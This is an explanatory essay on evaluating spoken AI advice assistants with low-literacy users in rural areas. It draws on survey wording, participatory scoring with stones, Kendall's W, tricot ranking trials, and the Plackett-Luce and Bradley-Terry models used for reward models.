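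Answer scales made of faces require no reading, but people still have to interpret the expressions. For *A mixed-method pilot study to improve patient satisfaction in rural Uganda*, Warren, Nankya and colleagues (2018) built a tablet app for patients leaving a clinic and planned to use four faces, from a smile to a frown. Patients said the biggest smile looked sarcastic, so the team switched to two ticks, one tick, one cross and two crosses, coloured from green to red, with a recording in the local language.

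People learn ticks and crosses at school too, so the recording may have mattered more than the symbols. Only 16 of the 1,904 patients who started the questions failed to finish, but finishing doesn't show that they understood the questions. A researcher was also there to help, and some patients, particularly older ones, needed a lot of help. The team did not note which patients could read.

On a ladder scale, the respondent points to a rung, with the worst at the bottom and the best at the top. The best-known version, which the psychologist Hadley Cantril introduced in the 1960s, runs from 0 to 10 and is used to rate life as a whole. Showing the scale as height plausibly helps someone unused to numbers, but it doesn't give her a standard for judging the assistant. No study here compared ladders with spoken options, and Laajaj and Macours warn that questions with visual aids need more explanation,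 which will vary between interviewers.

### Questions about what happened

Splitting a four-point scale into two questions means the user never has to remember more than two options at once, which suits a phone call. The interviewer first asks "Did the advice help, or did it not help?" and then "A little, or a lot?" The first question should include both answers, because "Did it help?" invites a yes just as a statement does. This approach is based on sound reasoning more than on testing.

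The Ugandan app also started with a general question, asking patients for an overall rating before asking whether each of a list of possible reasons applied. When the clinic ran out of certain blood pressure medicines in the fourth week, more patients chose "they didn't have what I needed". Staff could not have identified this problem from the overall rating alone.

Frequency questions, like those in the maternity survey in Nairobi and Lusaka, may draw fewer answers given out of politeness. But The Hospitalist, a magazine for American hospital doctors, warns that patient surveys of this kind are open to biases similar to those in satisfaction surveys. Frequency questions also require several occasions to compare. A farmer who has phoned twice can't say what "usually" happens, and "sometimes" may mean once to her and ten times to somebody else. Asking for a count is clearer: "You phoned three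 times this month. How many times did you have to repeat your question?" The developer can check some of the answers against the call records.

Open questions need no scale, and they can expose a bad question that scores well statistically. In *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8 (CSQ-8)*, McGrath, El-Vecih and colleagues (2026) phoned 337 Syrians who had used mental health and counselling services during the war. The eight-item questionnaire had excellent internal consistency, 0.92 on a measure similar to alpha. But the answers did not fit the single underlying "satisfaction" that the questionnaire is meant to measure, and two items performed worst.

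One item on the questionnaire asked whether people would recommend the service to a friend. Of the 41 who would not, 34 gave the stigma of mental illness as the reason, and 32 of those were women. Some feared that a recommendation would reveal their own visits, or that the friend would take it as an insult. Women scored lower than men on the full questionnaire, but a four-item version without this question showed no significant difference.

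The other item was whether people would come back. Of the 46 least satisfied participants, 45 said they would. Some valued a counsellor who listened, and others had nowhere else to go. McGrath and colleagues did not report literacy, but this problem has little to do with reading and would also arise with an assistant. A woman might not tell anyone about a good answer on contraception, and a farmer might keep calling a bad service because it is the only one.

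Such explanations take a lot of work, since somebody has to listen to, translate and sort them. Staff at the Ugandan clinic asked for open questions, but the researchers refused, partly because of patients' low literacy. Low literacy is a reason not to ask patients to type, but they could still have answered aloud.

### Checking a question before using it

A question can first go wrong in translation. In back-translation, one person translates the question and a second, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. Laajaj and Macours found many faults this way, especially in the personality items. Phrases such as "active imagination" puzzled even their university-trained interviewers.

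Back-translation can miss unfamiliar wording, because two educated translators may agree on a formal word that no villager uses. McGrath and colleagues therefore also changed their questionnaire from formal written Arabic to conversational Syrian Arabic. A developer can test for this problem by reading the question to a few people with low literacy and having them ask a neighbour the same question in their own words.

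Cognitive interviews go further by asking people to explain their answers. After "Was the advice useful?", an interviewer might ask "What were you thinking of when you said yes?" If several people mention the friendly voice, the question is measuring the assistant's friendliness rather than the usefulness of its advice. The Syrian team couldn't conduct full cognitive interviews because of the conflict, but the open follow-up questions served some of the same purpose. The Kenyan team first asked people what the questions meant to them, then tested the questionnaire on 120 farmers and dropped questions that nearly everyone answered the same way.

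The interviewer can use practice items to teach the scale before asking the real questions. For example, she might ask a farmer to rate a very good harvest and then a failed one. If the farmer gives both a 4, he is not using the scale as intended, and the interviewer can switch to a choice between two answers. The evaluator should keep him in the results and record the switch, because dropping everyone who fails the practice items would leave too few of the people the survey is about.

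Comprehension checks show whether people understand the questions, for example by asking for one fact in two ways. Interviewers need a script for explaining questions, because they can easily give away the answer when trying to help. In Kenya, the choice of interviewer accounted for 9% of the variation in personality scores, and for 16% among farmers who scored in the lower half on cognitive tests. Assigning interviewers at random lets an evaluator measure this effect.

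Question order also matters. The personality scores were more stable when the personality questions came last in both interviews (0.73) than when they came first (0.60). People found abstract questions odd at the start, while talking about farming put them at ease.

### Rewriting a chatbot survey item

Chatbot surveys often ask people to rate their agreement with a statement such as "The assistant's responses were relevant and useful" on a five-point scale. A version for the farmer who phoned about yellowing cotton leaves might look like this.

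| Change | Wording | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | "The assistant's responses were relevant and useful." | It makes two claims, in words few people use in speech |
| Keep one idea | "The assistant's advice was useful." | She has to average over every call, and yes is the easiest answer |
| Name the event | "On Tuesday you phoned about the yellow leaves on your cotton. Was the advice useful?" | Yes is still the easiest answer |
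| Offer both answers | "Did that advice help, or did it not help?" | She may not have tried it, or may be praising the voice |
| Ask what happened | "What did it tell you to do about the leaves?" Then: "Have you done that, or not yet?" | Somebody has to interpret the first answer |

The last version needs a follow-up question that depends on the reply. The interviewer asks what happened to the leaves if she has followed the advice, or what stopped her if she hasn't. She might have had no money for fertiliser or not caught its name, and a rating of 2 would not distinguish between these.

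When and where people are interviewed also matters. Patients in Paraguay reported 40% less satisfaction when interviewers waited a few days and asked them at home, according to the World Bank post.

To turn the answers into figures, a reviewer compares what the farmer remembers with the recording of the call and marks it as right, partly right, wrong or forgotten. A second reviewer marks a sample of the same answers without seeing the first reviewer's marks, and how often the two agree shows how reliable the marking is. The farmer can still claim out of courtesy to have followed the advice, but she can't easily repeat advice she never understood. If she remembers the wrong dose, the developer has found a dangerous failure, even though she might still have rated the advice 5.

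## What did participatory appraisal learn about judging with stones, pictures and groups?

Rewording a question makes it easier to answer, but the interviewer still chooses the topic and writes down the reply. A farmer who can't read has no way to check what the interviewer wrote. Participatory rural appraisal (PRA) replaces the written record with something she can check, such as heaps of stones that she places herself and can move if she changes her mind.

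### From rapid appraisal to PRA

Participatory rural appraisal (PRA) grew out of rapid rural appraisal, which researchers developed from the late 1970s as a quicker way to learn about villages. In *The Origins and Practice of Participatory Rural Appraisal* (1994), Robert Chambers describes his frustration with experts' brief visits, which he calls "rural development tourism". The visitors stayed near roads, came in the dry season, and met more men than women and more leaders than poor people. They were also too polite to ask to see the worst conditions, so courtesy can bias visitors as well as villagers.

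Chambers also objected that whoever writes a questionnaire decides in advance which problems people can report. His companion paper, *Participatory Rural Appraisal (PRA)* (1994), describes a case in the Philippines where agricultural staff wrote a questionnaire around the problems they thought important. They concluded from the answers that farmers' most pressing problem was declining soil fertility, and spent two years on research, but the farmers didn't adopt the results. In later open conversations, the farmers explained that their main problem was a weed that forced them to leave fields fallow for a long time. A developer who asks only whether an assistant is clear and friendly could likewise miss that it recommends a product no local shop sells.

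In rapid appraisal, outsiders took the information away to analyse it. In 1988, teams in Kenya and India began to help villagers do the analysis themselves, and Indian charities then developed many of the methods. By early 1994 this approach, participatory rural appraisal (PRA), had spread to at least 40 countries. Practitioners talk about "handing over the stick", which means the facilitator gives a villager the stick for drawing on the ground, sits back and tries not to interrupt.

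The two approaches therefore differ in who does the analysis, and both can use stones. A developer who asks farmers to score some answers and leaves with a photograph of the result is doing rapid appraisal. Chambers considers that valid and useful, but it doesn't give villagers the control that PRA is meant to give them.

### Cards, stones and beans

Pile-sorting needs only a set of cards. In *Coping strategies for household water insecurity in rural Gambia*, Bose, Dreibelbis and colleagues (2024) used it with 27 villagers, 16 of whom had never been to school. The team first made the cards from earlier research and their own interviews about water shortages. Each card had a picture with a short text below it, and a fieldworker explained every card aloud in the participant's preferred language.

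Participants first ranked everyday uses of water by importance and said whether any were missing. Next they sorted ways of coping with a shortage into piles for "often", "sometimes" and "never", and said when they had last done any of them. Finally they showed who in the household had priority for water. They explained their choices as they went, and the researchers learned that the many people who kept washing their faces during a shortage often did so for social reasons. A farmer could similarly sort cards for the advice she has received from an assistant into "did it", "tried and gave up" and "ignored it", and the interviewer could ask about each pile.

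Proportional piling also shows how much more one thing matters than another. Adnie, Yesigat and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Major Livestock Diseases in the East Gojjam Zone, Amhara Region, Ethiopia*, describe the steps they followed with ten groups of livestock owners:

1. The group names the main problems in keeping livestock.
2. The facilitator draws a circle on paper for each problem.
3. The group divides 100 stones among the circles, giving more stones to worse problems.
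4. The researchers count the stones and add up the scores from all the groups.

When participants divide 100 stones into heaps, each heap is a percentage, but they can compare the heaps by eye without knowing what a percentage is. Because they judge by eye, a difference between 23 stones and 26 probably means little. Catley and Admassu warn that the method requires very careful explanation, and that researchers have mostly used it with herders who are good at diagnosing disease and remember past cases well. Other people may not have such detailed knowledge.

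Economists have used a similar method to ask people how likely they think an event is. In a common version, the interviewer gives a person ten beans and asks her to put none on a plate if the event certainly won't happen, ten if it certainly will, and a number in between if she is unsure. To check that she understands, the interviewer can ask how likely she is to go to market within two days and then within two weeks. The second pile shouldn't be smaller, because anyone who goes within two days has also gone within two weeks.

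The economists Adeline Delavande, Xavier Giné and David McKenzie reviewed such studies in 2011 and concluded that people in developing countries can generally understand and answer questions about probability. In an experiment in India, they varied the number of beans, how they set the range of possible outcomes, and the order of the questions. The answers changed little, although using more beans and more preset intervals made them somewhat more accurate. A farmer could use beans to show how likely she thinks it is that an assistant's advice will save her crop, and the developer could later compare her confidence with the harvest.

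In matrix scoring, the facilitator lays out a grid with the things to be compared along the top and the criteria down the side. The group then divides a pile of stones among the things, one criterion at a time. For *Community Perception on Trypanosomosis, Parasitological, and Entomological Studies in Two Selected Districts*, researchers in southern Ethiopia used 30 stones and represented each cattle disease with a picture of something familiar. They included some diseases that everybody knew well, so that if a group gave one of these the wrong signs, the researchers would know something had gone wrong with the exercise.

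All these methods keep the answers visible. Someone comparing three spoken recommendations doesn't have to remember her earlier scores while she considers the last one. If she sees she has given one of them almost no stones, she can add more. In a group, a neighbour can object, and the facilitator can point to a large heap and ask why it is so large. Chambers calls this "interviewing the matrix" and says practitioners often neglect it, though it is often the most fruitful stage.

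In his experience, people also look at the stones more than at the visitor, and become less aware of the visitor as they work. This might reduce courtesy bias, but he offers no experiment to support the observation. The Gambian participants sorted their cards in individual interviews, so they could see and correct their answers but had no neighbours to challenge them.

### Do separate groups agree, and are they right?

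Some of the most careful tests of these methods come from veterinary medicine, where officials distrusted them. Catley (2003), in *Validation of Participatory Appraisal for Use in Animal Health Information Systems*, repeated the same exercises with separate groups of livestock keepers in southern Sudan, Kenya and Tanzania. He expected some people to exaggerate whichever disease the visitors seemed to care about, in the hope of free treatment, so he told them he was interested in livestock diseases in general and had them score five at once. This is a kind of blinding, which a developer can copy by mixing answers from the assistant under test with answers from other sources.

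To measure agreement between groups, Catley used Kendall's coefficient of concordance, $W$. Suppose that $m$ groups each rank $n$ things, and let $R_i$ be the sum of the ranks that thing $i$ receives. If there are no ties,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average of the $R_i$. When all the groups give the same ranking, the sums are as far apart as possible and $W$ is 1. When the groups' rankings cancel out, the sums are equal and $W$ is 0. The formula uses only the order of the heaps, so a group that divides its stones 10, 3 and 2 counts the same as one that divides them 6, 5 and 4.

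Researchers in this field commonly call agreement weak if $W$ is below 0.26, moderate up to 0.38 and good above that, as in *A Study on Indigenous Knowledge on Animal Disease and Medicinal Plants*. These labels are generous. With $m$ groups, the average rank correlation between pairs of groups is $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, so a $W$ of 0.38 among 12 groups corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.32. If groups rank things at random, $W$ averages $1/m$ rather than zero, so three such groups would average 0.33, which counts as moderate agreement.

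To test validity, Catley compared the herders' scores with those of veterinarians. Twelve groups of Nuer herders in Sudan scored the signs and causes of five cattle diseases. Twelve Kenyan veterinarians who had never worked there filled in a paper version of the same grids using 20 buttons. A statistical program sorted the diseases by the similarity of their scores and placed each Nuer disease name next to the veterinary term Catley had matched it with. The result was the same for five diseases scored by Orma herders in Kenya and by veterinarians from Tanzania.

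The Nuer groups and the veterinarians still differed in places. The Nuer groups gave loss of tail hair a median score of 20 for a wasting disease called *liei*, while the veterinarians gave it a median of 0 for trypanosomiasis, an infection spread by biting flies. They may have been scoring different things, because *liei* covers several diseases and Catley had written "trypanosomiasis" on the veterinarians' sheets for simplicity. The veterinarians also disagreed among themselves about which of the diseases ticks cause ($W$ = 0.08), whereas the Nuer groups agreed that ticks cause none of them. When users and experts score an assistant's advice differently, either side may be wrong, or they may have understood the question differently.

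Laboratory tests are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. In Tanzania, herders' piles of stones indicated a link between chronic heat intolerance and earlier foot-and-mouth disease in the herd, and antibody tests supported it. Hannah, Grace and colleagues (2012), in *Participatory prevalence estimation*, examined cattle in western Kenya, took blood and stool samples, and compared the results with what farmers had told them. They concluded that farmers who were not specialised herders could also estimate how common diseases were, though they also found limits to this knowledge. Alders, Ali and colleagues (2020), in *Participatory Epidemiology*, still insist on laboratory confirmation when investigating a disease.

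People can also judge each other's circumstances well. In a study in South India that Chambers describes, experienced investigators surveyed 412 households and classified them by wealth, while groups of local people sorted the same households. The two classifications matched for 62% of households. Senior researchers then examined about half of the mismatches and decided that the villagers had been right in 92% of those. Chambers doesn't report whether these researchers knew which classification was the villagers'. In Bangladesh, men's and women's groups agreed closely about which households were wealthy, but their classifications of health were similar in only about 40% of cases.

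Chambers suggests that such rankings agree when people share the relevant knowledge, understand the criteria in the same way, care strongly about the subject and see no advantage in misleading anyone. Herders ranking cattle diseases meet at least the first three conditions. Farmers judging an assistant's advice about an unfamiliar pesticide don't meet the first if nobody in the village knows the right dose. The evidence therefore supports asking farmers whether advice is affordable or suits their land, but gives little reason to trust their scores on whether an unfamiliar dose is safe.

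Enthusiasm can make evidence look better than it is, as Chambers says of his own work. Four groups in a village in Tamil Nadu counted its population by different methods, and all got 355. Chambers photographed their maps and circulated the pictures, and only later thought to ask whether the groups had exchanged figures. He believed they hadn't, but wondered whether he would have collected the maps if the numbers had differed. Photographs of villagers absorbed in scoring an assistant's answers could mislead a developer in the same way.

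### Whose opinion do the stones show?

Scoring sessions are usually public, and people don't always say in public what they think in private. The anthropologist David Mosse made this argument in 1994, after working on a farming project in western India. He found that PRA sessions tended to produce an official view of the village that presented the priorities of influential men as everyone's. Women were often absent or said little. Villagers also learned what the project could offer and asked for that.

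Several contributors to Bill Cooke and Uma Kothari's collection *Participation: The New Tyranny?* (2001) went further, arguing that participatory methods can strengthen powerful people by presenting their preferences as the community's decision. Cooke added findings from social psychology, for example that a group may choose something riskier than its members would alone, or agree on something none of them wants because each thinks the others want it. If so, a lively discussion that ends in consensus can make a judgment worse.

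*Annotated bibliography on participatory consultations* (Siddiqui, 2014) distinguishes people who aren't invited from people who attend but can't get their opinions heard. Organisers can have good reasons for leaving people out. Adnie and colleagues, for example, chose community leaders, traditional healers and elders as their main discussants because these people know a lot about cattle. But the same choice would be a poor way to find out whether an AI assistant works for the poorest women in the village.

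Chambers had conceded much of this by 1994. He wrote that one person may overrule a group, that women often lack enough uninterrupted time to take part, and that poor people can end up worse off if only the better-off participate. He proposed separate sessions for different groups, and he thought that objects help quiet people. He cites a British organiser of neighbourhood planning who found that "the talkers nearly always win" in ordinary meetings, but timid people could use a physical model to put down their ideas without speaking.

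Placing a stone helps a timid person contribute only if the others leave it alone, and a dominant neighbour can move a stone as easily as he can interrupt. A facilitator can watch who moves the stones. She can also ask each person to choose privately before the discussion, for example by dropping a stone into one of several covered pots. If most people choose one answer in private and the group then settles on another, the developer should report both results and ask the participants why the answer changed. The discussion may have corrected a mistake, or one person may have pressured the others.

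Not everyone wants to answer in private. On the Jos Plateau in Nigeria, Majekodunmi, Fajinmi and colleagues planned to interview herders individually, but the herders were unwilling, so the researchers questioned them in groups of 5 to 25 instead (*Social factors affecting seasonal variation in bovine trypanosomiasis on the Jos Plateau*, 2013). The researchers don't explain why the herders refused. They may have felt safer together, or wanted to hear what the others told the visitors. Chambers also reports that people sometimes discuss a sensitive subject more freely in a group than alone with a stranger. But the Nigerian team recorded most answers as the whole village's, so they lost any disagreement among the villagers. It seems best to let people choose between a group and a private interview, and to keep the two sets of answers separate.

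Critics also question whether pictures are as easy to understand as the people who use them assume. Chambers writes that the ability to read diagrams is nearly universal and doesn't depend on being able to read text. Villagers know what the symbols on their own map mean, but those given a designer's card have to guess, as the Ugandan patients did with the smiling face. A drawing of a bottle could mean medicine, pesticide or cooking oil. Before using a card, a developer should ask a few people what it shows, without hinting at the answer.

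Facilitators also influence the result. They usually decide what goes into the grid, how to explain it and when to end the discussion. Chambers asks them to examine their own behaviour critically, which is good advice, but it is hard for anyone else to verify that they have done so. A developer can check their influence more directly by recording the sessions and, as with interviewers, assigning facilitators at random.

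Participants also need to know what their scores will change. Alders and colleagues reproduce a scale by Jules Pretty with seven types of participation, from being told what will happen to acting on one's own initiative. Scoring an assistant's answers usually falls under consultation, in which outsiders listen but don't have to act on what they hear. The facilitator should explain this at the start so that nobody tailors their scores in the hope of better services.

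### A worked example: three answers about yellow leaves

Suppose twelve women in a cotton-growing village compare three spoken answers to a question about yellow leaves. Each answer comes from a different version of an assistant, and neither the women nor the facilitator knows which is new. The facilitator plays each recording twice and puts down an object to stand for it: a few grains of fertiliser for "spread urea", a cup of water for "drain the field and wait a week", and a lump of earth for "have your soil tested". The women repeat each answer in their own words, so that they don't score something they misheard.

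Participants practise by dividing 15 stones among three familiar crops according to how much water each needs. If they give most of the stones to the crop that needs the least, the facilitator explains the method again. After practising, they divide 15 stones among the answers for each criterion.

| Criterion | Spread urea | Drain the field | Test the soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 6 | 7 | 2 |
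| Affordable | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Trusted | 8 | 3 | 4 |

Next the facilitator asks about the grid:

- "Why does the soil test have only two stones for being clear?" If nobody knows where to take the soil, the answer needs a place and a price more than it needs simpler words.
- "Why do you trust the urea most?" The women may say that the local dealer recommends it too, in which case the score reflects familiarity.
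- "Who would have placed these stones differently?" A woman whose field never floods may say that the advice to drain it is useless to her.
- "What matters to you that isn't here?" They may mention who would have to do the work, and the facilitator can add a row for it.

*How Does an Artisan Cooperative Impact Food Perception and Consumer Behaviors?* (Brogan, Dooley and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar use of follow-up questions with women's craft cooperatives in Rwanda and Kenya. The women put stickers on a poster to show how often they bought or ate different foods before and after joining, and the researchers asked about the changes. The researchers treat the sticker counts as a sign of what matters locally and don't claim that they are statistically significant.

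The developer can learn from this grid that the women find draining by far the cheapest option and that the soil-test answer needs work. The grid doesn't show whether urea is the right treatment, which an agronomist would have to judge. If standing water caused the yellowing, the most trusted answer could waste the women's money.

Column totals are an unreliable way to rank the options, because the women haven't said how much each criterion matters. Draining gets 20 stones in total, urea 17 and the soil test 8, but if trust counts double, urea beats draining by 25 to 23. The facilitator could ask the women to divide another pile of stones among the criteria to show how much each one matters.

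The scores are also only relative. The women have to place all 15 stones even if every answer is terrible, and if all three answers improved equally, the grid might look the same next year. To track progress, the developer could add a fixed comparison to every session, such as a recording of a local extension agent answering the same question.

Finally, twelve women who have heard each other's reasons have together produced one judgment. Suppose three more groups repeat the exercise, and the four groups rank the answers on trust as follows, with 1 for the most trusted.

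| Group | Spread urea | Drain the field | Test the soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of ranks | 5 | 11 | 8 |

The average sum is 8, so the squared differences are 9, 9 and 0, and $W = 12 \times 18 / (16 \times 24)$, or about 0.56. Four groups ranking three answers at random would agree at least this closely about one time in eight, even though a $W$ of this size is usually labelled good agreement. With eight groups, a $W$ at least this high would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred. A developer who can't arrange that many sessions could instead ask each woman for a private judgment, for example with tricot, in which each participant tries three unnamed options and picks the best and the worst.

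## Can ranking a few options replace giving scores?

Tricot, short for triadic comparison of technology options, came out of disappointment with trials that farmers judged in groups. In many of these trials, a village grew several new crop varieties on a shared plot, and farmers met there on a field day to rate them. *The tricot approach* (2024), by de Sousa, van Etten and colleagues, describes Misiko's detailed study of one such trial. Farmers visited the plot only a few times, so they judged mainly by how the plants looked on the field day. When they planted the seed at home, the varieties often performed quite differently, and few farmers adopted them.

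Ratings also caused problems because people use scales differently. According to van Etten, Steinke and de Sousa's *Introduction to the tricot approach*, farmers need very little training to say which of three plots did best. Senior men could also dominate the group, as in participatory appraisal. Social scientists working on maize trials in Africa noticed that women and younger farmers spoke more freely when each had their own plot to judge, though this is the field teams' impression, not a test result.

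Jacob van Etten proposed the method in 2011 to deal with these problems, and farmers have since planted about 150,000 tricot plots. He and his collaborators did much of the research on how well it works, so little of it is independent.

### Three packets of seed

*The tricot approach* (van Etten, Manners and colleagues, 2020), a practical guide, recommends testing 8 to 12 options in a trial and giving each farmer three. Software draws the sets at random so that they overlap. For example, one farmer might get crop varieties 1, 4 and 9, and another might get 4, 7 and 12. Because both farmers grow variety 4, it links all five varieties. With enough links, researchers can compare varieties that no farmer grew together, even if some farmers drop out.

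The packets are labeled only A, B and C. The farmer plants the three varieties next to each other and treats them like her usual crop. At set times during the season, she answers two questions about each trait, such as which variety gave the best yield and which gave the worst. The one she doesn't pick ranks second. Only after giving all her answers does she learn the varieties' names and which did best on her farm and across the trial.

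A booklet made for cassava trials in Rwanda illustrates each question with two drawings, one for each extreme, such as the most and the least vigorous plant. The farmer writes a letter for each drawing. This requires little reading, but a farmer who can't recognise or write a letter has to give her answers aloud to a field agent, in person or by phone.

The designers needed several attempts to make the form this simple. In early pilots, farmers had to rank four varieties, including their own, and the packets had numbers. A farmer who wanted to say that packet 3 came second could easily end up saying that packet 2 came third. Most farmers needed a field agent's help with the form, and often filled it in after the season ended. The designers switched to letters and two questions per trait, then added pictures and cut each question to a couple of words.

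### From separate choices to one ranking

If politeness raises all of a farmer's ratings equally, it doesn't change their order, so ranking removes its effect, even if some farmers are more polite than others. Ranking doesn't remove favouritism towards one option, so researchers still have to hide the options' names.

To combine the rankings, researchers mostly use the Plackett-Luce model. It gives each option $i$ a positive number $w_i$, called its worth, and treats a ranking as a series of choices. The farmer picks the best option with a probability proportional to its worth, then picks the next best from the two that remain. The probability that she puts $i$ first, $j$ second and $k$ third is

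$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = \frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j+w_k}\times\frac{w_j}{w_j+w_k}$$

If A, B and C have worths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the six possible orders have these probabilities:

| Order | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 | 0.300 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 | 0.200 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 × 0.5/0.7 | 0.214 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 × 0.2/0.7 | 0.086 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 × 0.5/0.8 | 0.125 |
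| C, B, A | 0.2 × 0.3/0.8 | 0.075 |

Even A, the best option, comes last in 16% of rankings, so a farmer who puts it last hasn't necessarily been careless.

Researchers estimate the worths by finding the values that make the observed rankings most probable. Option $i$ beats option $j$ with probability $w_i/(w_i+w_j)$, so only the ratios between worths matter. Suppose A's worth is twice B's among farmers who grew both, and B's is 1.5 times C's. Then A's is three times C's, and A should beat C 75% of the time, even if nobody grew the two together. Van Etten and colleagues compare this to a world sports ranking, which can rank teams that have never played each other.

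If an option loses every comparison, its best-fitting worth is zero, and the data can't show whether it was slightly or far worse than the others. *Estimating on-farm genotypic performance and variability using ranking data* (Dorado-Betancourt, van Eeuwijk and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which this happened mainly when varieties differed a lot and each had few plots. The order of the varieties was still usable.

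A single ranking can also hide differences between farms. De Sousa, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *gosset*, analysed trials of ten bean varieties in Nicaragua. One variety ranked low for yield overall, but on farms with more early rain it had an estimated 63% chance of beating a standard variety. Likewise, a developer who records which farmers have wells can see whether a version of an assistant suits only those farmers.

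### Can farmers rank correctly?

Steinke, van Etten and Mejía Zelan (2017), in *The accuracy of farmer-generated data in an agricultural citizen science methodology*, tested this with 35 farmers in Honduras, 18 of them women. At each of five sites, a farmer had planted three varieties of common bean side by side. Groups of five to eight farmers looked at the plants for a few minutes without discussing them. An interviewer then asked each person separately for the best and worst variety on up to four traits, and a local agronomist answered the same questions.

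Agreement among the farmers is Kendall's $W$, as in Catley's studies of herders. To compare a farmer with the agronomist, the researchers used Kendall's tau. With three varieties there are three pairs, and

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{3}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both people put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, one swapped pair gives 0.33, and random answers average zero.

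| Trait | Farmers | Agreement among farmers ($W$) | Average farmer's agreement with agronomist ($\tau$) | Significant differences in pooled rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant vigour | 22 | 0.676 | 0.76 | All three varieties |
| Plant architecture | 26 | 0.280 | 0.51 | Worst from the other two |
| Pest resistance | 13 | 0.337 | 0.54 | Best from worst |
| Disease resistance | 11 | 0.174 | 0.33 | None |

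The tau values describe individual farmers. When Steinke and colleagues pooled the rankings, the resulting order matched the agronomists' on all four traits. A pooled order of three varieties would match by chance one time in six, so the match on disease resistance alone is weak evidence. Matching on all four traits by chance would happen about one time in 1,300 if the traits were independent.

Individual judgments of disease were very noisy. A $W$ of 0.174 among 11 farmers corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.09 between two farmers' rankings. Spotting a disease early takes close inspection and some knowledge, whereas vigour is visible from a distance. Some farmers who disagreed with the agronomist may also have had a different idea of what a good plant looks like.

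The test was closer to a field day than to a real tricot trial, since most of the farmers had never seen the plots before. People who watch their own plants all season may do better, particularly on disease. The researchers also judged accuracy against only one agronomist's opinion at each site. They didn't choose farmers by literacy, so the results don't show whether those who can't read rank as accurately as those who can.

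### How many farmers, and at what cost?

Steinke and colleagues used the Honduran results to simulate larger trials. With 12 varieties, 50 farmers could tell them apart by vigour about as well as 200 could by disease resistance. They estimated that 150 to 200 farmers would be enough for 10 to 12 varieties, even if up to a fifth dropped out. They assumed evenly spaced differences between varieties and left out mishaps such as mixed-up seed, so real trials may need more farmers.

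De Sousa and colleagues later recommended about 150 farms for 12 varieties. Each farm grows three, so each variety gets about 37 readings. They calculate that this gives a 95% chance of detecting a difference between varieties of 0.8 standard deviations of the plot-to-plot noise. The number of readings needed rises with the inverse square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large would take about 600 farms. They advise beginners to learn the procedure with only 50 farmers first.

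A ranking also contains less information than a measurement. *Geographic sampling*, a guide to planning tricot trials, estimates that a trial needs about 20 measured plots per variety for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation. Dorado-Betancourt and colleagues found that ranks usually need about 30% more plots for the same precision, which would raise the number to about 26. That is a modest increase if the alternative is to teach every farmer to measure.

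The cost comparison comes from Rwanda, where 155 farmers each grew three of 11 varieties while 50 others each grew all six varieties in a conventional trial. (The paper calls the crop maize in its text and potato in its table.) The tricot trial had 465 plots and the conventional one 300, but a tricot plot is less informative because it is compared with only two others. With $t$ varieties in sets of $k$, its relative efficiency is

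$$E = \frac{t}{t-1}\times\frac{k-1}{k} = \frac{11}{10}\times\frac{2}{3} \approx 0.73$$

so the 465 plots were worth about 341 conventional ones. The tricot trial cost $1,517 and the conventional trial $1,829, or $4.45 and $6.10 per equivalent plot, a saving of 27%.

Much of the saving came from using less seed on smaller plots, which has nothing to do with ranking. Without seed and fertiliser, which aren't needed to test an assistant, the costs are $3.55 and $4.14, a saving of 14%. The tricot trial also spent nearly four times as much on materials, so a developer shouldn't expect to save 27%.

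Tricot also didn't lead more farmers to adopt varieties, at least in the one comparison that de Sousa and colleagues describe. In the area where Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras meet, 146 of 739 tricot participants were growing a variety from the trial three years later, compared with 74 of 394 in a group-based programme, about a fifth in both cases. Several of the varieties weren't on the market yet, which may have kept both figures low.

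### What ranks leave out

Ranks, like stones divided among options, show only how the options compare with each other. Two farmers can give identical rankings even if one harvests half a tonne more per hectare from every variety. Breeders and some of the authorities that approve new varieties objected to relying on ranks alone, because ranks don't give yields in tonnes per hectare and are hard to convert into money. Nigeria's variety release committee has nevertheless been piloting the method, according to *Examining gendered cassava trait preferences through commercial seed business*.

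One solution is to send field agents to weigh the harvest on some of the farms. Another is to let farmers measure it themselves, for example by counting the tin cans of grain each variety fills. *Accuracy of farmer-generated yield estimations of common bean in decentralised on-farm trials* (Nabateregga, Dorado-Betancourt and colleagues, 2025) compared farmers' measurements of bean harvests with technicians' and found a correlation of 0.96. The average difference was close to zero, which matters just as much, because the correlation could be perfect even if farmers overstated every harvest by half.

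Farmers' rankings also agree well with measured yields. Dorado-Betancourt and colleagues compared the two in trials of groundnuts, maize and sweet potatoes. After allowing for noise, the correlations between varieties' estimated performance ranged from 0.96 to almost 1. In both maize trials, the same farmers ranked the varieties and measured the yields, which explains some of the agreement. In the groundnut and sweet potato trials, technicians or trained lead farmers measured the yields, and the correlations were still 0.96 and 0.98.

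Advice has no equivalent of the tin can. A developer could ask whether the user would call again if she could only have the answer she ranked best, but politeness can affect her reply when she judges one answer on its own. Comparing each answer with a fixed reference, like the extension agent's recording in the stone-scoring example, seems safer. Cassava farmers in Nigeria suggested planting their own preferred variety beside the three test varieties so that they could judge each against one they knew, and the researchers adopted the idea.

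### The pairs used to train language models

AI companies already collect relative judgments in large numbers. Typically, an annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. With only two options, the Plackett-Luce model becomes the older Bradley-Terry model. Developers commonly use it to train a reward model, a program that learns to give each answer a score $r$. They set $w = e^r$, so that

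$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so these scores have no absolute level either. A reward model can learn that one answer is better than another without learning whether either is good enough to give to a farmer.

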